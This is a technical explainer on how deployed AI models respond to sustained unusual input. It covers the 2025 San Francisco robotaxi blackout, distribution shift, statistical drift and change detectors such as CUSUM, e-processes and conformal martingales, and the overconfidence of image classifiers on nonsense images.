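# How deployed AI models respond to sustained unusual and noisy input

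## Unusual inputs and where a model can store their effects

A deployed AI model is one that people or other software already use. Its input stream, the sequence of inputs it receives over hours or months, will include some unlike anything the developers prepared for, such as images from a fogged camera or a corrupted file pasted into a chat window. Such an input can make the model's output wrong at that moment. It can also change something the model stores, so that later outputs stay worse after ordinary inputs return. This lasting harm can occur only if the model has somewhere to store the change, and models differ a great deal in how much storage they have.

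### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights in much of the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on those streets. According to the company's filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer.

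According to Waymo, this worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion.

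The city's account is less favorable to Waymo. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 separate incidents between 2 PM and midnight, against six on the Saturday before, and an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. They also report that a Waymo car was in the path of fire crews at the substation at about 2:20 PM, well within the hours that Waymo describes as free of notable issues. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. A fleet could block a few roads and still be mostly working, but the two accounts differ on when the trouble started.

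The cars could handle any single dark signal. Waymo's blog post on the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. What was unusual was meeting so many at once, and the weak point was the remote staff of about 70 people. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" and apparently no software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions without contacting remote staff, as Wang reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

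Those repairs apply only to blackouts. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets in a storm, according to Campbell's (2026) *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

### Shift, noise and anomaly

A distribution describes which inputs turn up and how often. Yang, Zhou and colleagues write it as P(X,Y), the joint probability of an input X and its correct label Y (*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). For a traffic-light classifier, this covers how often each kind of photograph turns up and how often its correct label is "red". Distribution shift means these probabilities differ between training and use.

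An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data chosen as the reference for normal, usually the training data or ordinary traffic. Noise is variation that carries no information about the task, such as camera static or random typing errors. An anomalous input is rare or malformed relative to normal traffic, whether by accident or design. All three definitions depend on the reference. For example, a dark traffic light is an anomaly on most Saturdays, but dark lights were normal inside the blackout area on December 20.

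Researchers distinguish changes in how inputs look from changes in what they contain. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct label for any given input the same, as when a red light appears in fog. Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, such as a kind of signal for which the classifier has no label. The distinction matters because the classifier should still answer "red" in fog but should give no answer for an unknown class, since every label available to it is wrong.

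The same division applies to text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the example of a program trained to judge IMDB film reviews that then receives GoodReads book reviews. Words of praise such as "beautifully" stay roughly the same while the surrounding vocabulary changes, so this is a background shift. The paper notes that both kinds of shift often happen together and classifies each case by the more prominent one.

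Detectors can confuse new content with a change in appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods, built to catch new content, relied heavily on changes in appearance, so they could easily reject familiar objects that looked different. A simple statistical model of low-level image features detected the change in appearance almost perfectly. A high detection score can therefore result simply from the test images having come from a different camera.

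Unusual inputs also differ in intent. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) distinguishes natural corruptions, such as blur, snow and sensor faults, from perturbations that an attacker designs to mislead the model. Good results on accidental noise are weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker can search for the small change that does the most damage, which random noise would almost never produce. The paper also distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker gives deceptive inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with its training data. This second distinction blurs if a deployed model learns from its inputs or saves them, because a deceptive input can then have the same effect as poisoned training data.

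### What counts as normal after training on the web

"Outside the training data" is a workable definition of OOD for a small classifier, because somebody can look through the training data. It fails for models trained on much of the web. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) had to train a small language model from scratch to study how language models handle inputs that were certainly new to them. They trained it letter by letter on computer-written children's stories that they expected to contain no typing errors, so any typo would be new to it. Typos would not be new to a commercial model, because its training data contains millions of them.

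Checking for overlap with training data after the fact is laborious and gives only a statistical answer. *OODBench* (2026), a set of test images for models that handle both pictures and text, estimated how much its images overlapped in meaning with the training data of open models. It concluded with 95% confidence that the overlap was at most 5% for at least 90% of those models. Closed models needed a separate argument because outsiders cannot inspect their training data.

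Alternatively, normal inputs can be defined by the deployment. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, describe this change for CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions. The user supplies a list of class names, and an image is out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of them, even if CLIP was trained on thousands of similar images. For language models, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, define the distribution by the job given to an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling other software. Requests within that job are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. A request for a sonnet, though written in ordinary English, is out-of-distribution for an agent that handles bank transfers.

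This definition requires the operator to write down what normal is, and if they do it badly, legitimate customers will count as anomalies. Yang and colleagues insisted that the concept of normal be clear and reflect the real task. Their example is a "not-hotdog detector", for which steak, rice and cats are all anomalies.

Whether something rare turns up also depends on scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may give only safe responses in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. Similarly, a kind of input that makes up one request in ten million will probably never appear in a test of 100,000 requests, but will appear about 100 times in a billion. If rare inputs arrived independently, those 100 would be spread out. But in the blackout, one fleet encountered the dark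 signals on a single day, and a test that samples inputs one at a time will miss that kind of strain no matter how many it samples.

### Tokens, activations and the context

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole completion, tokens t+1 to T, given a prompt of t tokens, as a product:

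$$p(x_{t+1:T}\mid x_{1:t})=\prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1}p(x_{\tau+1}\mid x_{1:\tau})$$

Every factor on the right depends on all the tokens before it, including the model's own earlier output. The model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. So a line of gibberish at position 50 can affect the token at position 5,000 if the line is still in the context.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, passes each token through 32 layers, each of which produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Unusual input changes these numbers as well as the output. Suresh and colleagues measured the change with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a small set of active "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts. When every word contained a typo, their story model had nearly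 30% more active features in its sixth layer than it had on clean text.

### Four kinds of stored state

Activations last only while the model is processing an input. Serving software saves some of them to avoid recomputing them, but these are derived from the context and are discarded with it. An input can affect how the model handles later, unrelated inputs only by changing some stored state, and there are four candidates for that state.

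| Stored state | What it is | How long an effect lasts | Who can clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model computes | Until later updates overwrite it or someone restores an earlier copy | The operator |
| Context | The text the model can read when producing its next output | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the context | The user, by starting afresh, or the operator's software |
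| Recurrent state | A fixed-size set of numbers that summarises everything a recurrent model has read so far | Until later input displaces it or the state returns to its starting value | Whoever runs the model; a user only if a new session starts with a fresh state |
| External memory | Records that an agent saves outside the model and retrieves in later sessions | Across sessions, until someone deletes or corrects the record | The operator, and the user if the product exposes the records |

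Few systems have all four places to store an input's effects. Most deployed models keep their weights fixed between releases, though some keep learning from the inputs they receive. Only one family of designs has recurrent state, and external memory is limited to agents that write notes for themselves.

The number of people affected also depends on where the effect is stored. A spoiled context normally harms one conversation, while a harmful change to the weights may affect every customer. External memory can delay the harm, because a bad record may sit unused for weeks before the agent retrieves it. By then, everyone may have forgotten the session that produced it.

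The queue of requests that built up on December 20 fits none of the four rows. It was part of the service around the cars, and it could delay a car whose driving software had not changed.

### A test for lasting harm

State corruption means harm that remains after the input returns to normal, measured against an identical copy that was never exposed. Suppose that two copies of a model, A and B, both answer 90% of normal inputs correctly. Copy A receives 500 noisy inputs and gets 60% of them right. Copy B receives 500 normal ones. Then both receive the same 1,000 normal inputs in the same order. Three invented results show how to read the outcome:

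| Result | A during the noise | A afterwards | B afterwards | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary degradation | 60% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| State corruption | 60% | 78% | 90% | 12 points |
| Harder inputs, no corruption | 60% | 78% | 78% | 0 points |

Copy B is needed to tell the last two rows apart. Copy A falls from 90% to 78% in both, so anyone who watched only copy A would blame the noise in both. San Francisco's comparison of 42 incidents with six the week before has the same weakness. It shows that the day was bad, but not whether anything in the cars had changed. The city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service, but the power was still out in parts of the city, so the late peak is not evidence of lasting change either.

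The gap can also change over time. If it is 20 points over the first 100 normal inputs and zero over the last 100, the model has recovered by itself. If it stays at 12 points throughout, that suggests the harm will last until someone resets the model, which means returning some or all of its stored state to an earlier trusted version. The gap can even be negative, in which case exposure may have helped, as designers of models that learn in use hope it will.

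If a model picks its outputs partly at random, copies A and B will differ by chance. At 90% accuracy over 1,000 inputs, their scores can differ by about two and a half percentage points even if the noise did no harm. If the model also learns from normal inputs, giving them to copy B while copy A receives noise will change B too. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether to give B normal inputs or nothing during that period, and the two options test slightly different things.

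An ordinary benchmark can show how typos affect a model during exposure, and the test adds a check for effects that remain afterwards. Suresh and colleagues measured the effect during exposure. They found that GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, fell from 82.1% to 74.85% on a standard multiple-choice exam when 5% of the words in the questions contained a typo. If each question arrives in a fresh context and nothing else persists, a typo in one question cannot affect the next, so the gap on clean questions afterwards must be zero. If all the questions are in one long conversation, the gap may not be zero.

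When an exposed agent and its unexposed twin score differently, clearing one store at a time can show which store is responsible. Suppose the agent scores 78% after exposure and its twin scores 90%. Starting a new conversation raises the agent's score to 83%, so five points of the loss came from the old context. Emptying its external memory as well raises the score to 90%, so the other seven points came from the saved records.

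## From 1954: tests for a changing stream and estimates that resist outliers

Someone has to notice that the input stream has changed before they can compare an exposed model with its unexposed twin. Factory inspectors had the same problem long before AI models were deployed. An inspector who measures parts from a machine wants to know soon after the machine slips out of adjustment, but cannot stop the line for every odd part. In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published a rule for detecting such changes, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which engineers still use. Ten years later the Swiss statistician Peter Huber took up the related problem of estimating an average from data that include a few wildly wrong values. Much of the later work on monitoring and protecting deployed models reuses one of these two ideas.

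### Page's cumulative sum

Let x_t be the measurement at step t, in standard deviations above its normal average. (A standard deviation is the typical size of the ordinary scatter.) CUSUM keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero, and updates it at every step:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

Subtracting the allowance k each time stops ordinary scatter from adding up. The floor at zero matters too, because without it a long quiet period would leave a large negative balance that a later change would have to pay off. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. Here is the rule with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, leaving out the scatter for simplicity:

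| Step | Sum after a single spike of 4 | Sum during a lasting shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 (alarm) |

The spike is four times as large as the shift, but it triggers no alarm and its effect fades in seven steps. The shift triggers an alarm at step ten, or a few steps earlier or later if the measurements have real scatter. Two spikes of 4 would also trigger an alarm if no more than four normal measurements came between them.

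A lasting shift of 0.4 is smaller than the allowance, so it would set off the alarm only if random variation added to it. According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), setting k to half the size of a shift detects that shift soonest for a given rate of false alarms.

Even a stable process eventually triggers a false alarm. In an example from the statistics software company SigmaXL, with k at 0.5 and the threshold at 4.77, this happens once every 370 measurements on average. That rate may suit a machine that makes a few hundred parts a day, but a service that handles a million requests a day would get about 2,700 false alarms daily. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer, but real changes then take longer to detect.

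### Estimates that resist outliers

CUSUM assumes that the mean and standard deviation of normal data are known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from past data, which may itself contain anomalies. Suppose nine of ten readings are 10 and a sensor fault makes the last one 1,000. The mean is 109, which is far from every reading. The standard deviation is 313, so the faulty reading is only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, and a rule that flags anything beyond three would miss it. A more extreme reading would be no easier to catch, because it would also increase the standard deviation, and no reading in a sample of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

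The median of the same readings is 10, and it stays at 10 if the faulty value rises to a million. In 1968, Frank Hampel introduced a measure of this resistance called the breakdown point. It is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can move the estimate any distance. Replacing one value is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point falls towards zero as the sample grows, while the median's is one half. However, the median uses clean data less efficiently. When readings follow a bell curve, it needs about 57% more of them to match the mean's precision.

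Huber's 1964 proposal lies between the two. An estimate can be defined as the value that minimises the total loss over all the data, where the loss depends on the error r, the gap between a data point and the estimate. Squared error gives the mean. Huber's loss is squared error up to a limit δ and a straight line beyond it:

$$L_\delta(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta\\[2pt] \delta\left(|r|-\tfrac12\delta\right) & \text{if } |r|>\delta\end{cases}$$

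The gradient of the loss, its slope at r, measures how strongly a data point pulls on the estimate. For squared error the pull equals r, so the faulty reading of 1,000 pulls hundreds of times harder than an ordinary one. With Huber's loss the pull never exceeds δ. If δ is 1.5, the estimate from the ten readings is 10.17, whether the faulty value is 1,000 or a million.

The cap limits the influence of each data point, but not the number of bad ones. A median over the latest 1,000 inputs changes little if 100 anomalous ones are scattered among them, but after more than 500 in a row, the median is itself an anomalous value. Robust estimates therefore protect best against occasional bad inputs, while CUSUM is good at detecting long runs of them. Designers of models that change in use have since adopted robust methods too, including median-based normalisation in some adapting classifiers and Huber's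 loss in some neural memories.

### Drift detectors for data streams

By the early 2000s, models were processing endless streams of records such as card payments, and their operators needed to know when to retrain them. Researchers use the term "drift" for a lasting change in such a stream. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, needs only a record of whether each prediction was correct. It computes the error rate p since monitoring began and the standard error s, the amount by which chance would typically move p. It also stores p and s from when their sum was lowest. DDM signals drift when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by at least three times the stored s.

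DDM is slow to detect changes because it averages errors over all inputs since the beginning. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 20%. If this happens after 1,000 inputs, DDM needs about 240 more to raise an alarm. If it happens after 10,000, DDM needs about 640 more, because the new errors are averaged with more old results.

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published ADWIN (adaptive windowing) in 2007. It discards old data instead. It keeps a window of recent values and splits it at different points into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window is long while the stream is stable and shrinks soon after a change.

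Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, ran seven detectors from a popular software library on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 normal inputs followed by 2,500 changed ones. When the change was abrupt, ADWIN needed 27 inputs on average to detect it and raised a false alarm beforehand on 0.9% of streams. DDM needed 405, with false alarms on 9.2%. Four other detectors raised false alarms on more than 90% of streams. Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, did so on 99.6%. Farran used the library's default settings, as plenty of people will, so these figures partly measure how badly the defaults suited the data.

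### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level, run once on an amount of data chosen in advance, gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. An engineer who tests each day's fresh data has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, and is practically certain to get one within a year. If the engineer instead tests all the data so far each day, the chance rises more slowly because the tests share data, but it still rises. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard statistical bound meant to be wrong 10% of the time. When they recomputed the bound as data arrived, it was soon wrong at least once on more than 10% of the streams.

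The error is common in practice. Many companies use a strong language model, the "judge", to grade their product's answers. Some check the judge against human grades with a test that they rerun at every new observation. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried this on streams in which nothing changed, and the test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams for one dataset and 67% for another.

One fix is to divide the 5% among all the tests in ever smaller portions. This is valid, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it gave looser bounds than the method described next, so it detects changes later.

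### Betting that the stream has changed

Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the stream has changed, under rules that make every bet fair or worse than fair if the stream has not changed. For a classifier with a normal error rate of 10%, the gambler's money could double whenever the classifier makes an error and shrink to eight ninths whenever it is right. At the normal error rate, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. At an error rate of 30%, the money typically passes $20 after about 24 inputs.

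In general, the wealth M starts at 1 and each new input multiplies it by a factor b, which the gambler's bet determines before seeing that input:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\,b_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}[b_t\mid\text{past}]\le 1\ \text{ if nothing has changed}$$

If the expected factor is exactly 1, M is a test martingale. An e-process is a more general measure of evidence with the same essential property: whenever the observer decides to stop, its expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a bound on how often such wealth can grow large by luck:

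$$P\left(M_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20, or on some final date if that never happens. Because the bets are fair, the expected wealth is no more than $1. If the gambler reaches $20 with probability q, those cases alone contribute at least 20q dollars to the expectation, so q cannot exceed 1/20. The final date was arbitrary, so this limit holds however long the monitoring lasts. An engineer can therefore check the gambler's wealth after every input and sound the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, whereas CUSUM limits only how often false alarms occur.

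On Li's unchanging streams, an e-process raised false alarms 3% of the time. In Farran's benchmark, a monitor of this type had a false alarm rate of 3.8%, within its 5% limit, and detected the abrupt change after 77 inputs on average. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms in that benchmark and detected the change sooner. However, its guarantee covers only a single window, and Farran points out that false alarms can accumulate as a stream gets longer.

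Betting is also slow to detect a change that comes late. In the example above, 1,000 normal inputs would typically reduce the gambler's dollar to about 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. After the error rate rose to 30%, the gambler would need nearly 300 inputs to win back the dollar, and only winnings beyond that would count as evidence of the change. CUSUM avoids this problem because its total can't fall below zero, but a similar floor in betting would give the gambler a free new stake after every loss, and Ville's limit would no longer hold.

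### Tracking a deployed model's errors

Most of the detectors so far look for any change, when an operator usually cares only about changes that do damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas built the difference into their test. The operator chooses a loss, such as the share of wrong answers, and a tolerance, meaning how much extra loss is acceptable. The average loss to expect on a given kind of input is called the risk. Before deployment, labelled data give an upper bound on the normal risk. During deployment, the procedure computes a lower bound on the average risk so far, using methods that remain valid under constant checking. It sounds the alarm when

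$$\text{lower bound in deployment} > \text{upper bound before deployment} + \text{tolerance}$$

For instance, if the upper bound is 12.5% wrong answers and the tolerance is five percentage points, the operator gets no alert until the lower bound exceeds 17.5%.

They tried this on a small network trained on clean handwritten digits, giving it either clean or distorted digits in batches of 50 and allowing a 10% increase in the error rate. Of the distortions they tested, only translation, which moves the digit within the image, consistently triggered the alarm, though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. In a second experiment, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A detector that responds to any change could have raised an alarm for every distortion and fog level.

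*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), a later paper on the same task, shows that its method detects larger increases in risk sooner, on average.

Averaging since launch dilutes harm that begins late, as it does in DDM. If a model's error rate is 10% for 9,000 inputs and 30% afterward, the average takes another 3,000 inputs to reach 15%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and acting on the first one to raise an alarm. The drawback is that the lifetime limit on false alarms becomes a limit on their frequency.

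The larger difficulty is that somebody has to supply correct labels. The procedure accepts late labels, but that delays the alarm, and for many deployed models most labels never arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of true labels with machine-made ones. Li's monitor follows the same principle, with a cheap judge scoring every answer and an expensive one scoring a sample. It found quality problems at about a third of the cost of having the expensive judge score everything, though a few true labels are still necessary.

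### Monitoring with conformal martingales

To bet on a stream of images or patient records, a monitor first has to turn each one into a number whose normal behaviour is known. Conformal methods do this by scoring each input for strangeness, for example by the gap between the model's prediction and the true value, and ranking the scores. An input's conformal p-value is roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as large as its own. If the order of the inputs carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The gambler bets against this even spread. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that one very small p-value adds little to the gambler's wealth, but a sustained run of them makes it grow steadily. The method resembles CUSUM in this respect.

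A plain conformal martingale also reacts to harmless changes. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. An influx of young adults changes the inputs but makes the predictions easier. Patients older than any in the training data, or a new microbe that severely affects children, would be dangerous changes. WATCH runs two martingales to tell these cases apart. One monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the other starts to reweight the past data to resemble the new mix, so that it compares young patients mainly with earlier young patients. If the scores are still unusual after reweighting, WATCH raises an alarm. An alarm from both martingales suggests that the inputs are too far from the training data, while one from the second alone suggests that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. Vladimir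 Vovk had tried a similar diagnosis in *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) by splitting a martingale into two factors that respond to different kinds of change.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless change after 500 inputs. The model's predicted ranges still contained the true value at least as often as intended. The plain martingale raised an alarm anyway, but on average WATCH did not. On photographs with added brightness, WATCH raised an alarm at the most severe level but not at the mildest.

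They also introduced harmful changes and compared the delay with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, both with a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm:

| Dataset | Average delay, WATCH | Average delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 inputs | 537 inputs |
| Bike sharing | 190 inputs | 603 inputs |
| Superconductors | 173 inputs | 803 inputs |

WATCH is at least three times faster on all three. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the slower test must show that average risk has risen, while a martingale only has to detect a change in how the scores rank.

 

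The theory behind WATCH also needed correction because the first four versions of the paper left out an assumption. The fifth version gives a three-observation counterexample to the original theorem. Prinster and colleagues report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

### When the baseline absorbs the anomaly

Ranking each input against everything seen so far can make a lasting change look normal over time. Suppose a camera produces 1,000 clear images and then fogs over, and every foggy image scores higher than every clear one. The first foggy image gets a p-value of about 0.001. After 1,000 foggy images, half the pool is foggy, and the next one can get any p-value from 0 to 0.5. After 9,000, the range is 0 to 0.9, which is hard to tell from normal. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that the gambler's wealth can then start to fall, as the shifted data become the "new normal".

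In the simulations, conformal martingales consistently caught only sharp changes. Harmful and harmless slow drift produced similar curves. When the harmful inputs were present from the first day, the martingales did not grow at all, because there was no earlier normal period to compare with.

The monitor's pool is stored state, so an anomaly can have lasting effects even though the classifier's weights are fixed. If the fog clears and returns a month later, a monitor with 1,000 foggy images in its pool will react more slowly than an identical monitor that never received them.

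One fix is to compare every new score with a fixed reference set saved before deployment. The usual mathematics then no longer applies, because errors in that finite sample affect every later p-value, and a gambler could profit from them even if the stream never changed. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) solves this by calculating the exact probability of each possible next rank from the ranks so far. Shaer and colleagues instead reduce the payoff of every bet by enough to cover the possible error in the reference set. This lowers the gambler's wealth during long normal periods, so late changes are slow to detect.

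In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) keep the tax but divide the first dollar among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler waits until that time to bet, so someone always has an untouched stake when the change comes. The shares add up to one dollar, so Ville's limit still holds. They tested this on an image classifier that received up to 8,000 clean photographs and then heavily corrupted ones. The score was the entropy of the classifier's output, which measures its uncertainty and requires no labels. Researchers also monitor entropy in chat traffic. With 1,000 reference images and the longest clean period, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues also prove that under a lifetime limit on false alarms, the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the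 time before the change.

If the reference set is fixed, harmless long-term changes, such as a new camera, will keep counting as anomalies until someone updates the set. No betting strategy will detect a change that does not affect the score.

### Separating a changed model from changed inputs

All these monitors compare a model's current behavior with its past behavior. They don't use a copy of the model that hasn't received the unusual input as a control. If the model changes during use, this comparison can't distinguish lasting harm to the model from the effect of harder inputs.

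Li's work on judges offers a way to separate the two. Li set aside up to 200 items with human grades and had the current judge grade them again at regular intervals. The items never change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. A second e-process tracks those scores, and if it raises an alarm before or soon after the main monitor does, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on the other. The rule depends on checking often enough. In a test that changed the judge artificially and used only 50 items and a quarter as many checks, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

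The same method would work for a deployed model that might have stored something harmful. The operator would give it the same labelled inputs every day and see whether its answers get worse. If the model learns from its inputs, the operator should run the check on a copy, because the check would otherwise change the model.

Learning in use can also undermine the betting guarantee, which relies on exchangeability or a similar assumption about normal data. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that errors in the monitored forecasts can make a monitor's scores depend on one another, and that adaptation can strengthen this dependence. Chat messages also depend on the ones before them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each observation depends on the past. If a monitor ignores such dependence, its bets may no longer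 be fair, and a nominal 5% limit on false alarms may not hold.

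## From 2015: fixed image classifiers on nonsense and corrupted inputs

The easiest score to monitor in an image classifier is its confidence, which it already computes for every image. In the mid-2010s, researchers learned how misleading this score can be. The classifiers they studied had fixed weights and processed each image separately, so earlier images could not affect how they handled later ones. This makes them the simplest case of a deployed model under unusual input.

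### Confident labels for meaningless images

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits f₁(x) to f_K(x) for an image x into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{f_l(x)}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a digit classifier must divide that total among the ten digits even if the image shows a shoe. Ideally, it would give each digit 10% in that case.

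Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested image classifiers on nonsense images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which they presented at a conference in 2015. They used an evolutionary algorithm that changed images at random and kept a new one whenever the network gave it a higher confidence score for some class than any earlier image. When they used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced static that it labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

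AlexNet, a larger network trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was only 22%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. Images from a second program, which drew regular patterns, reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's confidence on real photographs. Many of these patterns contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

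Nguyen and colleagues favor the explanation that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. It labels everything on the baseball side of those boundaries a baseball, even though most images in that region look nothing like any training image. It can assign very high confidence to an image in the region that is far from every boundary.

Retraining the ImageNet network with an extra class for fooling images cut its median confidence in newly bred fooling images from 88% to 12%. The same method did not improve the digit network, even after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of its training set.

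All these images came from a deliberate search, whereas a broken camera produces noise by accident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) compared the two kinds of input in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. On smoothed random noise, mean confidence was 46% for a network trained on digits and 83% for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they searched near each noise image for the most misleading variant, both figures rose to 100%. Accidental noise is therefore less dangerous than designed noise, but 83% confidence is still far too high for an image of noise.

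### Why confidence can approach 100%

Hein and colleagues also proved that many networks must give confident answers somewhere. Their proof concerns networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The argument has four steps:

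1. Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a factor α. As α grows, the image moves along a straight ray away from the all-black image.
2. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k. The weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change, so each logit rises or falls at a steady rate.
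4. The class with the highest rate pulls away from all the others, and its probability approaches 1.

The gap between the leading class k and another class l is

$$f_k(\alpha x)-f_l(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\langle v_k-v_l,\;x\rangle+(a_k-a_l)$$

With two classes, equal constants and a gap that grows by 0.5 for each unit of α, the confidence is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The proof covers almost every starting image. It requires that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only increases the α needed to reach a given confidence.

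Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to real images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. When they scaled up random noise, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. After they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, each network still gave over 95% confidence to about 99% or more of the images. At a factor of 8, roughly seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum, so these images resemble the output of a badly overexposed sensor.

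Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network to spread its probabilities evenly on noise, including the most misleading variants they could find. Its mean confidence on such variants fell from 100% to 11%, and it made no more errors on normal photographs than before. But its mean confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with classes the network had not learned.

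### Reversion to a constant guess

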